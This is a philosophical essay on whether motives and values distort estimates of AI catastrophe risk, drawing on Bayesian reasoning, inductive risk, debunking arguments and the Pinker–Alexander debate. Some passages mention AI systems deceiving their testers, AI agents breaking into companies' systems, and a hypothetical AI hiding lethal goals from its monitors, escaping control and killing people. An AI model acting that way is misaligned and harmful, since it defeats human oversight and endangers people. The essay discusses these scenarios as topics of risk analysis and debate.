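The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an AI system deceives the people testing it. Ivan and Julia agree that the deception is three times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Karl doesn't want to believe in the danger, so he uses a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the evidence doesn't change his estimate.

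| | Before | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 1% (odds of 1 to 99) | 3 | 2.9% (3 to 99) |
| Julia | 20% (1 to 4) | 3 | 43% (3 to 4) |
| Karl | 1% (1 to 99) | 1 | 1% (1 to 99) |

The gap between Ivan and Julia grows from 19 percentage points to 40, although they read the evidence in the same way. An observer who saw Julia's estimate double while Ivan's hardly moved could easily conclude that one of them was biased. Five more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would narrow the gap, putting Ivan at 88% and Julia above 99%. But if the evidence is weak or mixed, they could stay far apart for years.

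Karl, who is biased, ends up less than two points from Ivan, so they would look almost the same in a survey. An observer who knew their exact odds would see that Ivan's had tripled and Karl's hadn't changed, but still wouldn't know why. An unbiased reader might also give the evidence no weight, because the test was badly designed or because they distrust the company that ran it. Druckman and McGrath find this problem throughout research on opinions about climate change. A person who rejects a scientific report because of its conclusion can end up with the same belief as a person who rejects it because they distrust scientists.

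*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* presents a mathematical model in which every person with a directional motive has an unbiased counterpart who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. Researchers therefore can't tell which of two groups is biased by comparing how the groups react to the same news, even if they follow both over time. Specially designed experiments can detect such bias, as those in Thaler (2020), *The Fake News Effect*, did for political subjects such as crime and immigration.

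Ivan and Julia could still be biased even though they treat new evidence alike. Either of them could have based their starting estimate, years ago, on what they wanted to be true or on the views of people they spent time with.

### When the same estimate leads to different decisions

People's actions are an even poorer guide to bias than their estimates, because values are supposed to affect actions. Bengio gives an example from 1939, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were discussing whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. They differed over which mistake to avoid. Fermi, who put the possibility at 10%, thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

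Anyone deciding whether to take a precaution can make two mistakes. A false alarm is a precaution against a catastrophe that wasn't coming, and a miss is a failure to take one against a catastrophe that was. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. The two are equal at a threshold, *p\**, above which it makes sense to act:

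*p\* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)*

Lena and Mark both believe that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 3%. Lena thinks failing to prevent a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, so her threshold for taking the precaution is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%, and she supports it. Mark thinks it would be 9 times as bad, so his threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, and he opposes it. Neither estimate is biased, so it would be wrong to accuse Lena of exaggerating the risk or Mark of denying it.

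A miss is only as bad as the harm that the precaution would have prevented. If Lena learned that the precaution would remove just one hundredth of the risk, a miss would be about as bad for her as a false alarm, and her threshold would rise from 1% to about 50%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which people should take a warning seriously. One objection is that a big enough imaginary disaster would then justify banning almost anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for Lena, whose estimate is 3%, but it doesn't help someone whose estimate is one in a billion.

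Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues from this risk that values are part of science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

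In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to monkeys but not to children, so a veterinarian and a doctor would need different verdicts on it, though both could use the same probability.

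Jeffrey's advice would prevent a common confusion in the debate about AI. If a forecaster believes 3% and reports 3%, Lena and Mark can each apply their own threshold. If the forecaster reports something else to influence their response, the forecaster's values replace theirs. If the forecaster says 12% to be on the safe side, Mark will support a precaution that he would oppose if he knew the real estimate. If the forecaster says there is no good evidence of danger, for fear of causing a panic, Lena may oppose a precaution that she would otherwise support.

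Rudner had already answered the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey denied that reporting a probability means accepting anything, but he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument had flaws but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

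Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made a more practical objection to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists have to choose between possible errors long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to see if it caused cancer. Experts counted the tumors on the same slides of rat liver three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and got a different number each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its rules because of the new count.

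A pathologist who calls every borderline case a tumor protects the public but may burden industry with needless regulation, while calling them all harmless spares industry but may endanger the public. Hiding from the pathologist which rats had received dioxin would help only partly, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, and most of the borderline cases were in rats given those doses.

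Douglas doesn't allow values to count as evidence. In her view, seeing a tumor because one wants to is bad science. But when the evidence leaves a choice open, she thinks scientists have to consider what would happen if they chose wrongly. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument to definitions of AGI, holding that social values should influence which definition is chosen because the choice has social consequences.

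Safety testers face choices much like the pathologists'. Suppose two teams read the same 100 ambiguous records of an AI system's behavior. The team more afraid of missing a dangerous system counts 30 cases of deception, while the team more afraid of a false alarm counts 5 and classes the rest as ordinary errors. Two neutral forecasters could then get different probabilities because they relied on different teams' counts.

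## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if a critic proved that values had raised many people's estimates of AI risk, whether through motivated reasoning or by influencing whom they spend time with, it would not follow that the risk is low. Drawing that conclusion would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is true or false.

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, credits the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen with coining the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. A few years later Hans Reichenbach insisted that where a theory came from and whether it is justified are separate questions. He apparently wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. As Srinivasan points out, if Reichenbach was right, his motive has no bearing on whether his distinction is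 a good one.

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a related habit, which is to assume that opponents are wrong and then explain how they came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis argued that a person should show that a claim is wrong before explaining why someone made the mistake. For example, if a man believes he has a large bank balance, someone has to check his sums to find out whether this is wishful thinking.

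Emil Michael broke this rule when he dismissed AI safety as the product of a dystopian ideology. But people can discuss motives without breaking it. In a 2026 essay from a Boston University lab, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues suggest that writers and academics accept weak arguments against language models because the technology threatens their livelihoods. They add that this doesn't refute the arguments, and then examine them, including the claim that using chatbots does serious environmental damage. They estimate that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's total of 14 tonnes. If those figures are right, the environmental argument is weak whatever the motives of the people who make it.

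### Why origins sometimes matter

Lewis's rule works well for bank balances because anyone can do the sums. When people can't check a claim directly, they have to rely on whoever makes it, and then it matters how that person came to believe it.

*The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan, 2015) describes a student, Charlotte, who sees what looks like a red book on a laboratory table. Her teacher tells her that a red light is shining on the table. Charlotte no longer has a good reason to believe the book is red, although it may well be.

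Having a cause does not in itself count against a belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. A cause is worrying when it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls such causes irrelevant influences. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction about meaning that those from Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments.

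Irrelevant factors influence everyone's beliefs, so Vavova looks for a way to tell the harmful influences from the harmless ones. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. They go home convinced that pets do. The experimenters then email them to say that hidden cues in the video had primed half of them to misread the data. A participant can't reply that the data were compelling and that she must therefore have been in the unprimed half, because a primed participant would say the same. She now has a 50% chance of having been misled. One of the experimenters might also have been primed at some time without knowing it, but she has no evidence that she was.

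Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think it is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it.

Suppose Nora chose between two equally good graduate schools by their weather. Nearly everyone at the school she chose expects an AI catastrophe, and hardly anyone at the other does. She now puts the risk at 20%, but she knows she would probably have said 1% if she had gone to the other school. By Vavova's principle, Nora should become less confident, and so should a student at the other school who says 1%. Neither can simply answer that she was lucky enough to choose the school that was right. But if Nora learned that people at the other school were much more likely to have been swayed by a professor's charisma, she would have an independent reason to trust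 her own estimate more.

White thinks that cases like this are troubling only because they reveal that equally capable people disagree. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have a reason to doubt their beliefs. If she is right, agreement within a field does not remove this reason for doubt when the same influence has acted on all its members.

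### Rebuilding an argument

Arguments about people's motives are often vague, so it helps to write out the premises and test each one. Swoboda and colleagues did this for three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk from AI.

According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues list four ways this might happen, such as by increasing hype and investment. For each, they consider whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI increased nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They also mention that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They conclude that the argument is largely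 unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with familiar failings such as recklessness, so people can work on those failings and largely ignore superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this premise is trivially true if every technological disaster counts as human frailty. People may also have to study the disasters to learn which failings matter most.

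The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think people couldn't stop a superintelligence once it existed, because it could copy itself and break into the systems it needed. They have more hope of stopping it earlier, but doubt that developers would recognize the danger in time or cooperate. Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on their definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. People might still be able to switch off a system with more uneven abilities.

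Only the checkpoints argument is directly about how likely a catastrophe is. The other two are about what people should pay attention to and spend money on.

None of the three is a debunking argument, which is an argument that people should give up or discount a belief because of how it arose. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* sets out the standard form with the example of a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who learned that they had the virus, and that it would have given them this belief whether or not it was true, should abandon the belief. A similar argument against concern about AI would have these steps:

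1. Concerned people's values caused them to believe that an AI catastrophe is likely.
2. Those values would have caused the belief whether or not a catastrophe was likely.
3. The belief has no other support that is independent of those values.
4. People should give no weight to a belief that arose in this way and has no independent support.
5. So people should give no weight to the belief that an AI catastrophe is likely.

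### Did values cause the belief?

Critics' evidence that ideology explains the priority given to AI risk is mostly about groups. The TESCREAL thesis, for instance, is about where a set of ideas came from and who funded them. It doesn't show why any particular researcher accepted them, and Hinton's reasons probably differ from those of someone who adopted the views of a college club.

The word "caused" is also ambiguous. Suppose Omar starts reading about AI because he cares about future generations, and what he reads convinces him that AI is dangerous. He wouldn't have the belief without his values, so in one sense they caused it. But their only effect may have been to get him reading about AI.

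Thomas Clarkson joined the campaign against the British slave trade out of moral conviction, and his work for it led him to search ships' muster rolls, which showed how many sailors died on slaving voyages. His convictions explain why he searched the rolls, but not what was recorded in them. A debunking argument therefore needs evidence that values affected what people concluded, not only what they investigated.

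### Would they have believed it anyway?

For Omar, this depends on whether he would have become just as worried if the evidence had been reassuring. Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* examines several attempts by philosophers to make such conditions precise. One is that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. This is too strict, because it implies that nobody knows they aren't a brain in a vat. A brain in a vat that was fed a perfect simulation of ordinary life would also believe it wasn't one.

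Srinivasan considers another condition more promising, that the person's method could not easily have led them to a false belief. But then the critic has to say what the method was. Omar's method could easily have misled him if it was to believe whatever effective altruists believe, but it may be fairly reliable if it was to read and weigh the arguments and test results. Srinivasan sees the same difficulty with her own feminism. A critic could say that she believes what a left-wing education taught her, while she would say that she has reflected on women's experiences. She thinks there is no neutral way to choose between such descriptions, because each side's choice depends on whether it already thinks the belief is justified.

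This is less of a problem for forecasts about AI than for moral beliefs, because observers can learn something about people's method from how they respond to new evidence, even if that seldom settles the matter. The critic's best evidence may be that some people were convinced long before there were capable AI systems to test. Bostrom was convinced by 2014, and his conclusion depended on general arguments about goals and power. A critic therefore has to show that he would have found those arguments convincing even if they were bad.

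### Does other support remain?

This is the weakest premise if it means there is no independent support. When AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, the break-ins were real whatever the values of the people who reported them. People with different values can also repeat a test of an AI system or check the steps of an argument.

A belief's origin is only part of the evidence about it. Srinivasan imagines that Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii. Going by Mary's record alone, the chance that Liz is there is 50%. But someone who has just seen Liz in Oxford has much better evidence and can ignore Mary. Similarly, a listener who has good evidence about AI has little need to know why other people are worried.

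However, the independent evidence for an AI catastrophe is much less conclusive than seeing Liz in Oxford. The break-ins show that AI systems can do damage their developers don't want, but to get from that to a 10% probability of catastrophe, people have to make many uncertain judgments, and values could have affected any of them. The premise is therefore more plausible about the exact numbers than about whether there is any danger.

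### What a successful debunking would change

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A group of researchers then raises the alarm, and the listener has no other new evidence. If the group is three times as likely to raise the alarm when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives

*new odds = 1/19 × 3 = 3/19*

which is a probability of 3 ÷ 22, or 13.6%. If the group's values alone would have produced the alarm in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener stays at 5%.

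A critic can greatly weaken the evidence a group's warning provides without proving that the group is driven by its values. Suppose an unbiased group would raise the alarm 60% of the time if a catastrophe was coming and 20% of the time if it wasn't, while a group driven by its values would always raise it. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that the group is driven by its values should expect an alarm 80% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't. The alarm's likelihood ratio is then 1.33, compared with 3 for a group known to be unbiased.

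| What the listener thinks of the group | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It is unbiased | 3 | 13.6% |
| There is an even chance that its values alone produced the alarm | 1.33 | 6.6% |
| Its values alone produced the alarm | 1 | 5% |

A 50% chance of bias therefore removes about four-fifths of the alarm's effect. But no amount of this kind of bias lowers the listener's estimate below 5%. That would happen only if the group were less likely to raise the alarm when a catastrophe was coming than when it wasn't, and hardly anyone accuses effective altruists of that.

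A listener who raised their estimate from 5% to 13.6% because of the alarm should go back to 5% on learning that the alarm was worthless. Debunking can therefore lower an estimate, but only by removing what the testimony added. If the 5% also came from the group, the listener should revise that too. If it didn't, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, 5% is still well above the 1.25% break-even point for someone who counts only people now alive.

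### When the arguments themselves come from a selected group

The strongest version of the debunking argument is aimed at people who say testimony doesn't matter because they have read the arguments for AI risk themselves. People who already feared AI wrote most of those arguments and chose which ones to develop and which to drop, so a reader might find the surviving ones persuasive even if there were no danger.

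To see how much this could matter, suppose a careful reader overlooks the flaw in a bad argument one time in twenty. Suppose also that if the danger is real, there is a sound argument for it, which the reader will see and find convincing. A reader who starts at 5% and is convinced by a single argument, which nobody selected, should multiply the odds by 20 and end up at 51%. Now suppose the group tried out 60 arguments and published only the most convincing. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of the 60 has a flaw the reader would miss is

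*1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%*

Finding a convincing argument is then almost as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is, so the reader should end up giving the danger a probability of only 5.2%. The argument itself looks equally good in both cases.

The best remedy is for people outside the group to look for flaws. If hostile experts would catch nine out of ten of the flaws that the reader misses, a bad argument has a 0.5% chance of surviving instead of 5%. The chance that at least one of 60 bad arguments survives then falls to about 26%, and the reader should be about 17% confident in the conclusion.

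Swoboda and colleagues found that this scrutiny has been patchy. Skeptics of existential risk have mostly made their case in opinion pieces and interviews, and hardly any scholarly publications develop it systematically. This helps the debunking argument, because few skeptics have tested the arguments for danger as thoroughly as supporters have developed them.

Swoboda and colleagues' own paper is a small example of the problem. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the paper finds all three skeptical arguments unconvincing. Readers can check the reasoning, including whether ChatGPT better explains the boom in investment, so the affiliation gives them little reason to reject it. It gives them more reason to wonder about the arguments the paper left out. Swoboda and colleagues examined the arguments they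 thought most popular, which may not be the strongest.

Selection matters less when a reader can verify each step of an argument than when the reader has only failed to find a mistake. A mathematical proof, for example, is no weaker because its author wanted the theorem to be true. Arguments about superintelligence can seldom be checked this way, because most rely on judgments about what a system that doesn't yet exist would do.

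### Whether the argument proves too much

Abolitionists, feminists and environmentalists mostly learned their views from particular people in particular places, and so did their opponents. If learning a belief this way discredited it, hardly anyone could keep a moral or political conviction, including the conviction that big technology companies have too much power.

Srinivasan notes that philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are especially likely to accept the rule that a method must not easily lead to false beliefs. A critic who used this rule to debunk every belief with an accidental origin would have to give up the rule as well, since accepting it also depends partly on the accident of where one trained. Lewis made much the same point about Freudians and Marxists, who could not call all thought tainted without including their own.

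White warns that demanding independent proof of one's own reliability leads to general skepticism, since nobody can independently prove that they are not a brain in a vat. Vavova avoids this problem by asking people to revise a belief only when they have a positive reason to think they are mistaken. By her standard, it isn't enough for a critic to say that effective altruists would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere. Evidence that their organizations hire people who are already worried about AI, or reward those who raise their estimates of the risk, would be a much better reason for doubt. Most people have no such evidence against most of their beliefs, so an argument based on it doesn't lead to general skepticism.

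A critic who has only the history of a belief can still use it to criticize the belief's effects. Srinivasan reads Nietzsche and Foucault as offering this kind of functional criticism. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, has argued that talk of human rights helped to justify Western intervention and left room for inequality to grow, which could be true even if human rights are real. Gebru and Torres's history, combined with evidence about the effects of AI safety, could support a similar criticism of the field. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that Moyn had blamed human rights for the failings of measures taken in their name, and people who work on AI safety could make the same objection.

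## The reply that low estimates are value-laden too

People who worry about AI often answer the charge of ideology by saying that values can lower an estimate as well as raise one, and that skeptics have careers, causes and worldviews too. Some versions of this reply explain a low probability much better than others.

### What skeptics might want to be true

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) catalogued the reasons why people dismiss the danger. Commentators may have no training in AI safety or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Yampolskiy also described motives for dismissing the danger. Researchers and executives whose funding and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe, and he compared them to the tobacco companies that vouched for cigarettes. He also cited a suggestion by the risk researcher Seth Baum that a machine able to outperform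 people threatens their sense of self-worth.

Yampolskiy likened skepticism about AI risk to climate change denial, because both cast doubt on a scientific consensus. But the consensus he meant was largely that of AI safety researchers, many of whom joined the field because they were already worried. He conceded that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than that about existing ones. He also listed at least one real argument among the causes of skepticism, Michael Shermer's objection that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of events and fails if any one of them doesn't happen. Yampolskiy put this under "professional skeptics", people predisposed to question everything. Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, may well be so predisposed, but his objection still needs an answer.

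Some of the catalog is out of date. Yampolskiy expected the AI industry to play down the danger, but several company leaders now issue the best-known warnings about it. A career in AI doesn't prevent people from giving high estimates either. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their careers might still have lowered their estimates, but the survey can't show whether they did.

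Yet the pressure Yampolskiy predicted has also appeared. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups, along with the officials and investors already described, are promoting the story that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston acknowledges that the groups warning about AI are also well funded.

Another version of the reply targets critics who work on AI's existing harms and may fear losing attention to a rival cause. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned about AI's existing effects and those concerned about future risks. The conflict became public when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training. Such rivalry explains why a campaigner would want other people to ignore extinction risk, but it is a weaker explanation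 of why the campaigner privately thinks extinction unlikely.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, is an example of how hard it can be to infer a skeptic's motives. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse. In the same article he defends Jacob Coxon, whose forecast he rejects, against people who had spread falsehoods about Coxon's career. A reader could suspect Marcus of resenting competition for attention, but someone who cared only about winning attention would have had little reason to defend Coxon.

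Kumar, the philosopher Joshua May and their colleagues suggest that opposing AI can also be a way to show moral seriousness and solidarity in polarized circles, where people who dissent can expect a pile-on. They borrow Dan Williams's idea of a "marketplace of rationalizations", where writers earn attention by supplying arguments their readers already want. However, they are objecting to weak criticism of chatbots, and they count extinction among the worries that people should take seriously.

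A person who wants to condemn AI has no obvious reason to think it harmless. If identity lowers their estimate of the risk, it probably does so through criticisms they have already made in public, because someone who has told their friends that chatbots are useless will find it awkward to say that later systems might overpower humanity.

Belief in steady progress can lead more directly to a low estimate. A person who has spent years documenting declines in violence and disease may find the idea of human extinction absurd before hearing the argument for it. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended progress in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and one critic wrote that a blind spot had given him too rosy a view of humanity's future. Past progress is evidence, since people have learned to manage many dangerous technologies. But it is poor evidence about rare disasters, because life can improve in most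 years while the chance of a terrible year grows. Living standards rose in much of the world during the Cold War, when a nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

### Wanting to be wrong

People who worry about AI risk often say that their own wishes would bias them toward low estimates. A commenter on a rationalist forum wrote that most "doomers" are technology enthusiasts who expect safe superintelligence to bring a better world, and perhaps to save them and their families from disease and death. The commenter felt a huge temptation to overrate the arguments that superintelligence would be safe and finally start building it.

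The same commenter admitted that people deeply involved in the debate also have reasons to believe in doom, including loyalty to their group and a desire to be proved right after taking a public position. Another commenter, on a political blog, called speculation about an AI apocalypse a way to gain status by showing off one's intelligence.

One person could have all of these motives. Someone might hope that AI will cure aging and also hope that their ten years of warnings, which their friends admired, were not foolish. A concerned person's love of technology therefore shows that they have one motive to lower their estimate, but not that this motive is stronger than the others.

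### Pinker and Alexander on the technology

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a debate about AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", but repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker responded in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

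Pinker reports that Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with an ending in which an AI waits until people think it is safe and then kills them with biological weapons. Robbins's (2026) satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* summarizes the dispute in Rand's voice. In it, both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker dismisses numbers like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points".

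Part of the argument is about what intelligence is. Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that his case doesn't depend on a philosophical account of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a compelling argument that the improvement will stop just short of human level. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, although developers often didn't train them specifically for those skills.

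Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. He says Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

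Alexander is clearly right about the trend in capabilities. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. A mathematician needs no laboratory, but developing a weapon that could kill everyone would probably take many trials, and people might notice any of them. The trend also doesn't show what the systems will try to do. According to Robbins, Alexander thinks that AI can acquire goals its builders never intended and that people will hand power over to it. Pinker thinks AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people supply is a kind of insurance, but it would last only as long as people were willing and able to cut off the supply.

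In November, Shermer (2026) asked whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker. The usual argument for the danger depends only on power being useful for almost any goal, not on such a desire.

Pinker has also turned Shermer's old objection into a calculation. In 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of the November essay, he lists six things that would all have to happen before AI killed everyone:

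1. Someone builds a superhuman AI that can invent weapons such as lethal, self-spreading nanobacteria.
2. It adopts the killing of every human being as a goal, or as a step toward one.
3. It hides this from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than 8 billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines.
5. It overcomes resistance from governments, armies, other AI systems and everyone who wants to live.
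6. It carries out the whole plan flawlessly in a world full of surprises.

For the result to be 30%, each step would need a probability of about 82%, which Pinker finds far too high. Small changes in the steps make a large difference:

| Probability of each step, if the earlier ones have happened | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 82% | 30% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.07% |

The calculation is a good test for anyone who holds a view like Alexander's, but the 82% is less absurd than it first looks. An AI that had already invented such weapons and fooled its makers would be much more likely to obtain the means to use them. The last two steps also overlap, since a plan that has beaten all resistance has largely succeeded. And the list covers only an AI that sets out to kill people. In one of the stories Pinker criticizes, people die as a side effect when waste heat from an AI's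 factories boils the oceans, and the probabilities of separate routes to extinction like this one have to be added together.

On the other hand, killing every person is very hard, and a 30% estimate of extinction has to account for people who might survive in bunkers. An AI catastrophe that killed or disempowered only a large part of humanity would not require all of steps 4 to 6, so even a reader who accepts Pinker's reasoning should consider it more likely than extinction. The table also shows how skeptical someone has to be for the ranking to change. Six steps at even odds still give a result above the 1.25% break-even point for a person who counts only people now alive.

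### What they say about each other

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's explanation of why some people worry about AI. He says their community shares a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit is to start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. This is a criticism of the arguments, which a reader can check, and the six steps are an attempt to support it. The aside about membership concerns only who holds the belief.

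Alexander accused Pinker of offering or spreading cruder explanations, such as that people fear AI because they are male, or that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker answered that he had never called Alexander names and that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. He also praised Alexander's integrity and said they shared a commitment to effective altruism, at least in its original, lower-case form.

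Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said that by now Pinker was "just being stubborn". Even if Pinker's failed forecasts came from an honest theory of intelligence that turned out to be wrong, they are a reason to give less weight to his next forecast about what AI will be able to do. They have less bearing on his doubts about extinction, which depend on more than AI's capabilities.

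### Who has to prove what

Skeptics often appeal to the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. As a principle about belief, it follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who starts by giving an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 to reach 10%, while someone who starts at 5% needs a ratio of only about 2. The principle applies equally to both people, but it doesn't determine which starting probability is right.

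That depends partly on what they compare AI with. People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, which makes another such prediction look extraordinary. But nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction, so this record is less reassuring than it seems. Someone who instead considers what happened to other large animals when humans spread across the world may find it more extraordinary that people would stay in control of machines far more capable than themselves. In the survey Alexander cites, a 10% estimate is not unusual among AI researchers, although a common belief can be wrong.

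Some people would rather avoid numbers altogether, but calling a risk "preposterous" also assigns it a very low probability, and one that is harder to test than "0.1%" because nobody can tell how low it is. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, an article on the fashion for quoting a "probability of doom", jokes that anyone vexed by the complexity of the question can "just make up a number". He is right to doubt the precision of such numbers, since Carlsmith's own estimate varied tenfold with his mood.

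The principle stops being neutral when people use it to decide what to do. A rule that nobody should act until a catastrophe is more likely than not sets the threshold for action at 50%. By the earlier formula, this makes sense only if a needless precaution would be as bad as a preventable catastrophe. A rule that developers must show the risk to be below 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing between these rules requires judging how bad one mistake is compared with the other, so a skeptic who insists on the first rule and a concerned person who insists on the second are both making value judgments.

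The right threshold also depends on the precaution. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI would sacrifice 250 units of benefits if the alarm were false and prevent 1,000 units of harm if it were true. The threshold for the ban is then 250 ÷ 1,250, or 20%. Suppose compulsory safety testing would sacrifice only 1 unit but prevent a tenth as much harm, or 100 units. Its threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 3% should support the tests and oppose the ban. It is therefore much more reasonable to demand extraordinary evidence for a ban than for testing.

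### Why few skeptics argue carefully

Swoboda and colleagues found that hardly any scholarly work develops the skeptical case systematically. A reader worried about AI risk might infer that skeptics have little except prejudice to go on. A skeptic writing on an effective altruism forum offered a different explanation. The writer argued that people who think AI may kill everyone have an excellent reason to spend their careers warning others and preparing answers to objections, while people who think it won't can work on something else.

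The skeptics who do write therefore tend to have some other motive, such as anger, politics or dislike of prominent people in the movement, and their writing is often hostile or careless. The writer admitted to some dislike too, but said they wrote mostly because they enjoyed it and had never earned any money from it.

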